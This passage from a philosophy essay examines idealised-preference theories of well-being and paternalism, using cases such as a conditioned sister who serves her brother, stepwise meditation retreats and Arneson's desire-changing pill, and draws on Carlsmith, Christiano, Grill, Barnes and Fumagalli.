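The first condition is close to Railton's theory, and the second is a reply to Johnston. The person need not know what she would want in C*, or recognise it as good when she hears of it, but she must care enough that finding out would give her some motivation to pursue it. The test states only a necessary condition, so it can only rule things out and leaves the rest to a theory of well-being.

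This test gives a welcome result about the community. At thirty-nine, Bridget doesn't care what she would want after a year of recitation and lost sleep, so the converted Bridget's wishes cannot make it good for her to join. But the test excludes only distortions that are temporary states or illnesses, so it doesn't exclude the effects of her upbringing. Bridget is awake, sober and calm, so she qualifies as a judge. If her parents also taught her that a good sister defers to her brother, the only improved judgement she cares about may be the one she would reach after asking him.

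Hawkins thinks this kind of difficulty is general. C* must reliably reveal what is good for a person, and everyone in ordinary optimal conditions must regard it as authoritative. She doubts that any conditions meet both requirements, because people disagree about which conditions improve judgement, and some readily trust judgements that are ill-informed or irrational. One of her examples is Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Maud might trust herself most after a long fast. If she is a poor judge of her own good while fasting, then caring about what she would think in that state does not connect her with her good.

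An idealised-preference theorist could reply that Hawkins measures the fasting Maud's judgement against independent facts about Maud's good, which subjectivists think don't exist. The theorist can let the conditions each person trusts determine that person's good, but then has to accept that if Maud trusts only the fasting Maud, more fasting is good for her.

It may also be unclear whether someone meets the second condition. Noggle points out that a person who holds a value will normally expect an ideal observer to share it. Maud might sincerely say she cares what a perfectly informed Maud would want, because she assumes this Maud would also be an ascetic. If we told her that the perfectly informed Maud goes dancing, she might conclude that the procedure had gone wrong.

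Hawkins would drop the requirement for goods a person does not yet have. She imagines an artist, Martha, whose recurring depressions improve her work. Medication would end them and make good relationships possible, but Martha would lose much of her creativity. Hawkins supposes that the medicated life would be the best one open to Martha, and argues that this could be true even if knowing all about it left her unmoved. Martha would only need to respond positively to that life, or at least to the goods in it that she was aware of, once she was living it. On this view, a large change can be good for someone who has no wish for it, but Bridget loses the protection that Rosati's test gave her. The converted Bridget responds very positively to obedience, so some other part of the theory would have to explain why the conversion was not good for her.

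### Which of her standards?

Rosati's test depends on whose judgement a person trusts. Other philosophers look for authoritative standards among her desires. One candidate is her second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't want this. If we count only the desires Harriet wants to have, we exclude this one by her own standard, and the colleague's failure does her no good.

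However, Harriet's wish to be rid of her malice is itself a desire, and the fact that it is about another desire does not obviously give it more authority. Noggle thinks that second-order desires seem authoritative only because they usually express something more central. He pictures a person's motives as a web, with the commitments he protects from idealisation at the core, supporting many particular desires nearer the edge. If a second-order desire conflicts with the core, he gives priority to the core. Suppose a man who has built thirty years of his life around his children reads a book about detachment and then wishes he cared about them less. On Noggle's view, his love for them would take priority over that wish.

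Replacing second-order desires with central commitments helps less with Friedman's obedient wife, who wishes that she did not mind washing the dishes. That second-order desire expresses her commitment to obeying her husband, which is probably more central than her dislike of washing dishes. Her upbringing would therefore still determine which idealised self counts.

The core may also contain a conflict. Noggle discusses a case that Rosati put to him, about a man he calls Randy. Randy has organised his life around the principles of the novelist Ayn Rand, who taught that selfishness is a virtue. His family and others find him rude and dogmatic, which puzzles him, and he would very much like to be less isolated. If friendship is also one of his core values, his commitments can't determine what would be best for him until he gives one up or reconciles them.

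Noggle compares such a person to sailors who rebuild their ship at sea. Randy can use the values he isn't questioning to decide between the two that conflict. He is then partly asking what kind of person to be, and Noggle believes this question shades into the question of what is good for him, since there is no sharp line between core and periphery. This sensibly describes how many people change. But the person needs other commitments to rely on while examining the doubtful one, and Bridget has only her commitment to service.

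In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius hopes to avoid both imposing an ideal that is alien to the person and uncritically accepting what people want. On her theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values, provided that they suit her emotionally, can be realised together, and are things she sees as making her life go well. A person values something in the fullest sense when she has a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and treats it as relevant to how her life is going. Values are therefore more stable than passing desires, and a person can fail to live up to them without knowing it.

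The theory lets us criticise a value for its effect on the person's other values. A woman with anorexia may value thinness above everything, but starving herself threatens her health, which she probably also values, and ultimately her life. She can't fulfil any values if she is dead, so this criticism has some force even if she cares only about thinness, and it doesn't rely on an outsider's judgement that thinness is a trivial aim.

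Bridget's service threatens neither her life nor any other value she holds. Her feelings support it, and she thinks her life goes well because of it. The converted Bridget could say the same about obedience. Tiberius accepts that a person may have several good lives open to her, with no single best one. But both Bridgets seem to meet Tiberius's conditions as they are, and those conditions don't settle whether it would be better to turn the first Bridget into the second.

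### Letting actual standards choose the procedure

Carlsmith considers what would happen if a person used their present attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would guide a powerful AI by what humanity would want under better conditions. It similarly requires that our wishes be extrapolated "as we wish that extrapolated".

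One problem is that people's views about procedures conflict, just as their other desires do. A woman may think both that she judges best after long argument with friends and that she judges best alone. Telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is, in Carlsmith's comparison, like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle it by voting under the best one.

A defender could reply that she is already working out her values, and that idealisation only has to complete that process, much as a computer finishes running a program. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a definite plan. For example, a man named Bob might set up a parliament of his possible selves to decide what he values, but the rules he chose for it might depend on the weather or on what he had eaten for breakfast. His view of which breakfast left him in the best state to choose the rules might also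 depend on what he had eaten.

Carlsmith also asks why attitudes to procedures should overrule all the others. Many people want their values to be consistent, so an idealising theorist may delete whatever causes an inconsistency. But a man who loves both adventure and security could reasonably treat consistency as one more thing he cares about, and tolerate some conflict to keep both.

His last objection to relying on a person's actual standards is that this would make them infallible. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Suppose she endorses a version of this method and then learns that it would lead her to give up something she cherishes. She might take that as evidence against the method. But if her endorsement fixes which method determines her good, she can't have endorsed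 the wrong one. Likewise, a man who preferred a procedure that locked in his present beliefs could not be mistaken in preferring it.

Conditioning makes this infallibility much worse. Bridget's parents shaped her ideas about whose judgement to trust along with her desires, so making those ideas infallible would protect her upbringing from criticism. Premise 5 of the dilemma was that a person's own attitudes cannot supply the standard because they too are products of conditioning. Harriet and Randy show that this is too strong, since people whose standards come from varied sources can use some of their attitudes to correct others. But the premise seems true of Bridget.

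### Letting idealised standards choose it

We might tell Bridget that she would choose a different procedure if she were better informed. This replaces her actual standards with her idealised ones, but we need a procedure for idealising her to find out what those are. Using the procedure her idealised self would choose would be circular.

A theorist can avoid the circle by looking for a self-ratifying procedure, one that people approve of afterwards, as Bridget approved of her year in the community. Carlsmith replies that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. A procedure that left someone wanting only to make paperclips could easily pass, and a skilled brainwasher could teach his victims to describe the treatment as enlightenment. Bridget would approve of the benign version of her year just as readily as the actual one, so self-ratification can't help us choose between them.

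A failure to self-ratify isn't conclusive either. A man might watch accurate footage of a slaughterhouse, lose his desire for meat, and wish he had never seen it. His regret shows that the experience was painful, but not that it distorted his values.

Mixing the two kinds of standard raises the problem of where to stop. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years while another ten checked every step. He then wonders why he shouldn't have a hundred copies, or a billion years, or checkers for the checkers. Running out of time is a fine reason to stop thinking in practice, but this procedure is supposed to determine what is valuable for Carlsmith. If a longer procedure would give a different answer, he needs a reason to prefer the shorter one.

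Carlsmith thinks partial agreement could be enough for many purposes, even if the answers never fully converged. No remotely plausible idealised version of him wants to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, however much those versions disagree about everything else. Similarly, many differently idealised Bridgets might agree that she would be better off if she did not dread asking for things. But the converted Bridget might welcome that dread as an aid to obedience, and we would have to decide whether she is plausible enough to count.

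Dorsey suggests that the requirement to idealise comes from subjectivism itself, though he thinks most subjectivists have misunderstood what it requires. If he is right, a theorist may have a reason to idealise that does not depend on whether the person endorses the procedure. The theorist would still need to show that the requirement is specific enough to determine which Bridget counts.

### Small steps

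Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Carlsmith by suggesting a middle way, in which we take small steps and let each self approve the next instead of jumping to a remote ideal self. An exhausted woman would approve of getting some sleep. Once rested, she might decide to spend a month thinking about her life, and then she might choose which friends to consult. At each step, she would be in a slightly better position to decide. This avoids the circle because the self before each step approves it, not the self that the step creates.

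It does not guarantee that the first self would approve of where the steps lead. Suppose that Ola cares about closeness to other people and about calm. Let *c* be the weight she gives to closeness, so that 1 − *c* is the weight she gives to calm. Then:

> Value of a life = *c* × closeness + (1 − *c*) × calm

She can attend four meditation retreats. Each one makes her calmer and more detached, and lowers *c*. Before each retreat, she knows exactly what her life would be like afterwards, and she goes if she values that life more than her present one.

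| Ola | *c* | Closeness | Calm | Her life, by her own weights | The next life, by her own weights | Her life, by the first Ola's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| After one retreat | 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| After two | 0.2 | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| After three | 0.1 | 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| After four | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | – | 4.5 |

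Every step passes, and by the end Ola has no close relationships, does not miss them, and values her life at 9. The first Ola values that life at 4.5 and the life she already has at 6, so she would have refused to go there directly. Nobody deceived her. The later retreats added less calm and took away more closeness, but by then she cared too little about closeness to object. If *c* had stayed at 0.5, she would have stopped after the first retreat, because the second would have gained her nothing.

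Someone who wanted to change Ola could exploit this. She would turn down a single course if she were told it would end her attachments, but they could divide it into steps small enough that she would accept each one. For example, Bridget's community might have begun with a quiet weekend.

Christiano offered small steps as a useful heuristic, not as a definition of what is good. He expected the heuristic to stop helping fairly soon, once people had dealt with the most urgent and obvious faults in their situation. Hard questions would remain about which further changes were improvements. He also thought that even simple steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and an early step can alter the balance between them. Ola's retreats are a good reason not to define her good by where the steps lead, but they don't give her reason, when she is exhausted, to distrust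 the judgement of her rested self.

### A veto for the first self

An obvious repair is to let the first Ola veto any later self whose life she values less than her own. She would reject the life that follows the third retreat, so the process would end after the second and leave her with a life she values at 6.5 by her original weights.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* similarly recommends committing to a limit in advance. Someone playing a computer game at midnight decides to play for ten more minutes, makes the same decision at 12:10, and is still playing at sunrise. Early in the evening, he could have committed himself to stopping at midnight, a natural limit because it is a round number. Ola would also have to set her limit beforehand, because the Ola who returns from the second retreat would vote to remove it.

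The veto protects Ola from gradually losing what she cares about, but it also preserves the first self's mistakes. Suppose the same table describes a woman who had a milder version of Bridget's upbringing. The closeness column measures her service to her brother, and the calm column measures how much of a life she has of her own. At first she gives the two equal weight. Over four steps, perhaps a job, some friends, a flat and a career, she grows out of her devotion. The first self's veto would stop her after the second step, while she was still doing a good deal of her brother's housework. Many people would want the veto for Ola but not for this woman, even though the numbers are identical. Bridget herself would not take even the first step, because she gives no weight to a life of her own.

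A weaker veto might let the first self block only lives she finds abhorrent. If she could reject any life she valued below 5, the process would end after the third step instead of the second. The woman would gain more independence, and Ola would lose more of her friends. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and the first self's preference about it comes from the same upbringing.

The first self also has to understand the lives she is judging. Ola can imagine being calmer and having fewer friends, but if the steps led to something like Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, she would have to either refuse what she could not understand or accept it on trust. In either case, her veto would no longer express a judgement about the life.

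### Choosing whom to heed

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she gives it some. She can still make ordinary mistakes about how to get what she wants, and she can treat what various idealised selves would want as advice. But if her values are not yet settled, she partly creates them by choosing, and can't find them just by working out what some future version of her would say. Carlsmith thinks such choices come up throughout idealisation.

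He argues for this with the case of someone who believes she should do whatever she would do if she had full information. Suppose she acquires it. Under her theory, she should do what a fully informed person in her position would do. She is now that person, so she has no better-informed self to consult and must simply decide.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that his friend could reject that self, along with the parts of himself that would produce it. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself who can visit any place or time and has unlimited patience, but is not much more intelligent than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, and if it made copies of itself and built a civilisation, he would still defer to it at first. He would become less confident as its values grew stranger to him, and he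 would decide for himself how far to follow it.

This attitude suits someone reflecting on her own life. Someone who feels very unsure of her values has little to lose by deferring to a wiser version of herself, but someone with firm convictions may have to give up something she thinks worth fighting for. The attitude would also let Ola limit her retreats without proving that her present weights are correct.

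But if Carlsmith's conclusion is right, idealised-preference theories lose much of their appeal. They were meant to provide a standard that belonged to the person but that she could still get wrong. If her choice of advisor partly creates the standard, she can't be wrong about that choice in the way that Lonnie was wrong about milk. Carlsmith accepts that such choices would in a sense be infallible. He hopes to show that they needn't be arbitrary, but admits that he hasn't worked out how.

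Bridget's upbringing would also shape her choice of which idealised self to heed. If she considers every possible version of herself and decides to heed only those who want to serve, Carlsmith can remind her that she is free to decide otherwise, but he can't say she has overlooked anything. And a friend who must decide now whether to persuade Bridget's brother to hire a housekeeper needs to know what would be good for Bridget before she has made that choice.

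## When does setting aside what someone wants become paternalism?

Bridget's friend, whom we can call Martin, has to judge whether she would be better off if her brother hired a housekeeper. He also has to decide whether to bring this about when she doesn't want it. Premise 6 of the dilemma conflates these questions by treating any standard from outside the person as a risk of paternalism. On a common definition, someone acts paternalistically if he limits another person's liberty or interferes with her decisions, disregards what she wants, and does so for her own good. So Martin can believe that service is bad for Bridget without acting paternalistically towards her.

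### From a judgement to an intervention

Even if service is bad for Bridget, it does not follow that Martin may end it. Many people think a friend has married the wrong man, but few conclude that they may break up the marriage. Martin would also need good reason to trust his judgement of what is good for her. The intervention would have to leave her better off overall, even after she had lost the only work she cares about, and the benefit would have to outweigh her claim to run her own life.

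A theorist who refuses to idealise preferences can still end up endorsing paternalism. Suppose a driver prefers safety to convenience but can't be bothered to fasten his seat belt. A law that makes him fasten it serves a preference he already has, so even someone who accepts the simple desire theory could support it. Philosophers call this weak paternalism because it overrides only a person's choice of means, whereas strong paternalism overrides their ends.

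Critics still have reasons to think that idealised-preference theories invite interference. If people can be mistaken about their ends as well as their means, a benevolent official has many more apparent mistakes to correct. He can't observe what people would want if they were better informed, so he has to estimate it, and he may fill the gaps with his own values. The theory also gives him a reply to anyone who protests. If Bridget says she doesn't want the life he has in mind for her, he can say that she would want it if she knew more, and her present wishes don't refute that claim.

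### Whose judgement, and how she could reach it

Interference is usually easier to defend if it relies on the person's own standards. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, and a surgeon gives him one anyway because most people in their society think his religion is mistaken. This is external paternalism, since the standard is not the patient's. In a case from medical ethics, Mr R. tells his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Two years later, he breaks his neck in a riding accident, which leaves him paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. After a few days, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. An intern who wants to refuse because the request conflicts with the values Mr R. has long lived by is proposing internal paternalism.

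The intern appeals to Mr R.'s "true self", meaning the stable commitments central to his outlook, and her evidence comes from his past. She could appeal instead to his "ideal self", meaning Mr R. with a better grasp of his options or more coherent values. If he also said he wanted above all to see his son marry next year, that would suggest he might want to live if his values were more coherent.

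But Mr R. might resent being given treatment he has refused just as much if the doctor cites his ideal self as if she cites her own opinions. So it also matters whether he could come to accept the standard by deliberating from what he values now, or only through a non-rational change, such as a conversion or a blow to the head. If he could reach it by deliberating, the intern can claim to be giving him time to do so. She should then delay disconnecting the ventilator without impairing his thinking. If he still wants to die after discussing it over a long period, she should concede that this may be what he really wants.

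Bridget might face interference from three directions:

| Proposed interference | Whose judgement sets the standard? | Could she accept it by deliberating? |
|---|---|---|
| At thirty-nine, Martin ends her housework because he thinks a woman should have a life of her own | Martin's | Probably not, since she values only service |
| At thirty-nine, the community takes her in by force because she will be grateful | Her own, at forty-one | No, only by going through the year |
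| At forty-one, Martin removes her from the community by force because she used to live for her brother | Her own, at thirty-nine | No, because she no longer values anything that would lead her back |

Most people would sympathise more with Martin's rescue than with the community's kidnapping, but both rely on a judgement that Bridget makes at some time in her life, and neither gives her a standard she could reach by deliberation. Appealing to her true self favours the rescue if that self is the one with the longer history. But the converted Bridget is already coherent, and more imagination might not change her mind, so her ideal self may want to stay. Asking whether the standard is her own therefore doesn't settle the matter, because the two most natural ways of identifying "her own" standard can give different answers.

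If we require that Bridget could accept the standard by deliberating, all three interventions fail. Like Shemmer's condition on advice, this requirement protects her from the community before the year begins, but it also protects the community from Martin once the year is over. The second result may be hard to accept, but it concerns only what Martin may do to Bridget. It does not imply that obedience is good for her, and it leaves him free to visit, argue and offer her somewhere to stay.

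### The inner rational agent

Welfare economists have had a similar dispute. They traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences and measured welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses experiments that undermine this assumption. In one, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at which of the same prices they would sell it. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier.

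Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the idea to defend nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented. For example, a cafeteria director might display the healthy food most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues observe that this makes the paternalism easier to accept, because the director seems to be helping customers avoid errors rather than acting as their guardian.

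Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell in detail, including its hunger and its dislike of losses, but they assume the agent inside is rational without offering any psychology of it. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no inner agent who knows the right price. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when a complicated tariff leads someone to pay more than she needs to for the same energy.

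This objection concerns how to define and measure welfare. Those who raise it deliberately set aside whether governments should be paternalistic, and they point out that Hausman endorses purification as a way of measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudges. He accepts a corrected account of what people prefer without concluding that officials should steer them towards it. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the behavioural economists' approach.

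Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers the objection by setting weaker conditions for what counts as an informed preference. He rejects theories that require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He counts a preference as informed if the person is able to form it from accurate information and considered judgement, even if it is partly inconsistent with her other preferences. A theorist can check whether a preference meets these conditions without supposing that the person has an inner self that already holds a perfect set of preferences.

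His main illustration is an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a woman valued the mug differently when choosing and when selling, as the two groups did. Offered $2, she would take or keep the mug under either framing, so the mug is better for her than $2. Offered $10, she would take the money either way. Offered $5, she would take the money if she were choosing and keep the mug if she were selling. At that price, the approach doesn't determine which is better for her unless one of her choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

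This is a good answer to the charge that economists have invented an inner agent, because it relies only on choices she would make. It also limits what a planner can claim on her behalf. If the customers in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria choose whatever the director displays most prominently, their choices don't show that fruit is better for them than cake, so the director would need some other reason for putting the fruit at the front.

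Fumagalli also argues that informed and consistent preferences are sufficiently connected with welfare, because satisfying them tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". This is convincing when the payoff is money or some goal the person already has. But if welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, the claim is trivial, and if we measure the payoff in some other way, that measure seems to determine what counts as welfare.

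He replies to four other objections:

- Some critics say that nobody can reliably reconstruct informed preferences. He answers that people's inconsistencies are rarely so widespread as to prevent it, and that researchers can also draw on other evidence, such as eye-tracking data that show which options someone looked at.
- Others say that a person's preferences are at best evidence of what is good for her. He replies that they are reliable evidence only if she is a good judge of her own good, which is hard to establish without a theory of what that good is.
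- A third complaint is that economists use "preference" for several different things, including patterns of choice and mental attitudes. He thinks that different conceptions can suit different purposes, provided that their users defend them.
- Finally, some would replace preferences with the more fundamental desires behind them. He answers that these desires may be vague, and that philosophers disagree about which of them are fundamental.

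Fumagalli regards the charge that informed-preference theories lead to unjustified paternalism as a separate matter. His defence would not help Martin justify interfering, because Bridget's preferences are well informed, consistent and unaffected by how her options are framed.

### Respecting more than one thing

Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that an official who follows someone's informed preferences while overriding her choice respects her only in part. He distinguishes respect, which is directed at a person's will, from care, which is directed at her well-being. He thinks that her choices and her actual preferences both express her will and deserve respect, and that the informed and coherent subset of those preferences, which he calls her true preferences, deserves more.

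Choices deserve some respect even when they are mistaken. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by accident, a colleague has good reason to intervene, but it would still be somewhat disrespectful to replace the wrap on her tray with a hummus one. To show that the disrespect doesn't depend only on her preferences or well-being, Grill imagines that she has picked one of two hummus wraps and has no preference between them. Swapping them would frustrate no preference about wraps and do her no harm, yet it would still be disrespectful. He thinks it would be disrespectful, though less so, even if she had no preference against interference.

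Grill's account of true preferences requires much less idealisation than Railton's account of an ideal advisor. Grill's procedure considers only the preferences relevant to the situation and removes as few as possible, keeping stronger ones over weaker ones, until the rest could all be satisfied together. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta more than any other woman, but he also wanted to marry any other woman more than his mother. Since Jocasta was his mother, the procedure has to remove at least one of these preferences. Because it never adds a preference, the community couldn't use it to attribute a wish for obedience to Bridget at thirty-nine, and Martin couldn't use it to attribute a wish to be a geologist.

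The procedure does sometimes justify intervening. John Stuart Mill thought a passer-by could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Grill adds a man who knowingly risks his life on the bridge because he wrongly thinks he can save his family on the other side. His actual preferences, taken together, favour crossing. But nothing he does can save his family, so the procedure excludes his preference for saving them and leaves his wish to survive.

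The same reasoning leads to a more controversial result for Jehovah's Witnesses. Many of them expect to live forever in a future paradise on earth. Grill holds that this can't happen, so a preference for it is not a true preference. Without that preference, a Witness's wish to recover may outweigh the wish to refuse blood. He concludes that doctors have some reason to give the transfusion even against the patient's choice, though the patient's choice and actual preference still count against doing so. So even a procedure that only removes preferences depends on someone's view of which hopes are false, and the patient would dispute that view.

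Grill cites Danny Scoccia's reason for distinguishing respect from care even if a person's well-being consists in satisfying her idealised preferences. Well-being depends on what a person wants at every time in her life, whereas respect for her autonomy depends on what she wants now and what she wanted in the past. If a nudge gives a customer a taste for fruit that she is later glad of, her gladness can show that the nudge benefited her, but not that the director respected her when he set up the display. Similarly, the community can't cite Bridget's future gratitude as evidence that it respects her. Scoccia also points out that some people hold an extreme ideal of self-reliance and would object to interference even with very risky actions. An official who says he is serving people's true preferences has to count their preference against interference too.

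On Grill's account, Bridget at thirty-nine has a strong claim to be left alone. She chooses to serve, she prefers it, and none of her other preferences conflict with it. If Martin hired a housekeeper against her wishes, he would therefore fail to respect her in each of the ways Grill distinguishes. But Grill does not think respect is always decisive, so Martin can consistently think that a housekeeper would do Bridget good, that hiring one would wrong her, and that he has to weigh the benefit against the wrong.

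Grill also recommends influencing people and their surroundings so that their choices, actual preferences and true preferences tend to agree, because we can then respect all three at once. One method he suggests, education in critical thinking, seems harmless. But the community also made Bridget's choices and preferences agree, as her parents had before it. If agreement is the goal, we still need a way to exclude methods like theirs.

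### People who have not settled for less

Overriding people is most dangerous when observers are wrong about them. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they value being disabled. Someone who assumes that disability is a misfortune may hear this as sour grapes and dismiss it as an adaptive preference, much as some readers of Nussbaum's cases dismiss the contentment of poor women.

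Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues that explaining disabled people's preferences away in this way begs the question. A deaf woman who would refuse a cure has presumably adjusted to being deaf, but people adjust to all sorts of limits. A man who can't bear children has usually adjusted to that, and nobody discounts his contentment for that reason. We treat the woman's adjustment as suspicious only if we already believe that deafness is bad for her, so the adjustment can't be our evidence for that belief.

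In later work, Barnes holds that disability doesn't by itself make a person better or worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* notes that, on this view, disability can still make life worse through discrimination or badly designed buildings. The entry also describes Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman's argument that people can realise most of the goods of life in many different forms. A deaf woman can't enjoy symphonies, but she can have equally rich aesthetic experiences through painting or landscape. If so, losing some options need not leave her with a worse life. One difficulty is that a person with fewer ways to realise a good has fewer to fall back on, so if the deaf woman also loses her sight, she can no longer enjoy paintings either.

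What a disabled person says about her life is good evidence that she values it, but weaker evidence about whether she would have been better off without the disability, especially if she has never lived without it. An able-bodied observer who has never lived with the disability has a similar problem, and he usually knows much less about her life than she does.

Even if a wheelchair user's contentment is a reliable guide to her own good, it doesn't settle what other people owe her. She may be happy to stay on the ground floor of the library and still be entitled to a lift. Some of the suspicion of adaptive preferences comes from the reasonable thought that a city shouldn't save money on lifts because wheelchair users have stopped asking for them. A council can install a lift for that reason without telling her that she is wrong about what is good for her.

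Disability is also a good test of whether an intervention can be wrong even if its result isn't bad. Critics of Barnes argue that if disability were neutral, it would be permissible to cause it, which hardly anyone believes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she answers that causing disability without consent is an unjustified interference in someone's life. She adds that it is risky, since the person may never come to like being disabled, and that it forces them through the difficulty of learning to live in a new way. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that causing disability still seems wrong in cases without these features. Barnes thinks people may have this intuition only because they already believe disability is harmful.

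Whoever is right about those cases, Barnes's reasons apply to Martin as well. Taking Bridget out of her brother's kitchen would interfere with her without her consent. She might never come to like another life, and at thirty-nine she would have to learn almost everything about living for herself. These are reasons against forcing the change on her even if we are sure the new life would be no worse.

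Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be good for someone when judged from one point in her life and bad when judged from another. After a transformative experience, what a person has come to want may be better for her, as she now is, than anything she would otherwise have wanted. Yet a different transformation might have been better for her earlier self. Terlazzo thinks this holds on all the main theories of well-being, including objective-list theories.

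This makes it possible to criticise Bridget's parents without denying that she now benefits from getting what she wants. A different upbringing would have been better for her as a small child, but for the woman they raised, keeping house may be better than any life Martin could arrange. Similarly, the year in the community may have been bad for Bridget as she was when it began, even if obedience is now the best life for her. Martin could then try to keep other people away from the community without having to force Bridget to leave. But he may believe that obedience is a poor life even for the woman she has become. If so, he has to explain what makes it poor, given that she wants nothing else.

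## Must a theory either accept the conditioned self's verdict or appeal to objective goods?

Martin believes that obedience is a poor life even for the converted Bridget, but he can't point to any desire of hers that it frustrates. He could give up that belief or hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Richard Arneson, a political philosopher who once defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, faced a similar choice and abandoned his definition, partly because of an argument about a pill.

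### Arneson's pill

Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so the pill will raise his lifetime desire satisfaction. As St. Jules points out in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, the case differs from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant illusions, because Arneson will have no false beliefs about his new life.

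Some invented numbers show how the pill wins. Suppose Arneson has forty years left and his desires have a total strength of 10. His desires about Sam, his family and his friends have a strength of 5, and he satisfies them to 80 per cent. Philosophy has a strength of 4 and goes half as well as he would like. Mountain biking has a strength of 1 and reaches 60 per cent. The pill would give him new desires with the same total strength, which he would satisfy to 95 per cent. Multiplying strength by satisfaction and adding up the years gives:

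> Without the pill: 40 × (5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6) = 264
>
> With the pill: 40 × (10 × 0.95) = 380

Even if we subtract 100 for the relationships and projects Arneson would abandon, the pill leaves him with 280. If satisfied desire makes a life good, he should take it, and a friend who cared only about his good should slip it into his coffee if he refused. A theorist can say that drugging him would be disrespectful even if it benefited him, but that doesn't explain why he should turn down a pill offered openly.

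John Rawls complained that views of this kind turn us into "bare persons", who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims". A bare person can love Sam, but is always willing to give up that or any other attachment for a life with more satisfaction overall. In the sum above, Arneson's family and friends contribute 160 of the 264 points, so on these views he should exchange them for anything that would contribute more.

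Perhaps the mistake is to add up desires in this way. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses Derek Parfit's case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with a strong desire for another injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful, and you have an ample supply. Each injection satisfies a strong desire, so the sum rises every day, yet becoming an addict seems to do you no good. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which concern a life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Heathwood instead counts only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, not for things she is merely disposed to pursue.

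Either change could handle the drug case but not the pill case. Once Arneson has taken the pill, television genuinely attracts him, and he may well prefer his new life as a whole. The same is true of Bridget and obedience. Heathwood is inclined to count desires even if people did not form them autonomously.

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a device that alters your brain so that you want everything that actually happens. You are fully satisfied but become lethargic, because you never want anything to be different. The paper argues that a natural line of reasoning leads desire theorists to favour this machine. If we judge a change of desire by the desires a person has afterwards, she does better to want things she can get. Wanting to take up woodworking is then better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting what she already has is best. If we judge the change by her earlier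 desires instead, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including the loss of the desires she had as a child.

### Refusing the pill without objective goods

A subjectivist could say that the pill would not benefit Arneson because he would not survive it. If losing all his central aims would end his existence, the satisfaction that followed would belong to somebody else. But most adults share few aims with the five-year-olds they once were, and we don't usually think that those children died. A man who leaves a racist movement after twenty years may also lose most of what he cared about, yet we say that he is better off, which implies that he survived the change. The pill could also work slowly, through changes that are each too small to end his existence.

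Even if the claim about identity were true, it would not help Martin. It would imply that Bridget ceased to exist during her year in the community and that a new woman now lives there, for whom obedience is good.

The subjectivist might say instead that the totals of 264 and 380 can't be compared, because they measure satisfaction from very different points of view. Arneson noticed that, if so, we should be "neither glad nor sad" for a friend's sake on discovering that the friend had swallowed the pill by accident. St. Jules adds that we would also have no reason to prevent it. The same doubt would probably undermine comparisons between different people, whose outlooks can differ just as much. Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons, but without them it is hard to say who most needs help.

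A more cautious version would treat the two lives as incomparable only when their totals are fairly close. We could then say that a pill would harm Arneson if it left him tormented by a desire for something impossible. But we would also have to say that a pill would be good for him if it raised his total enough.

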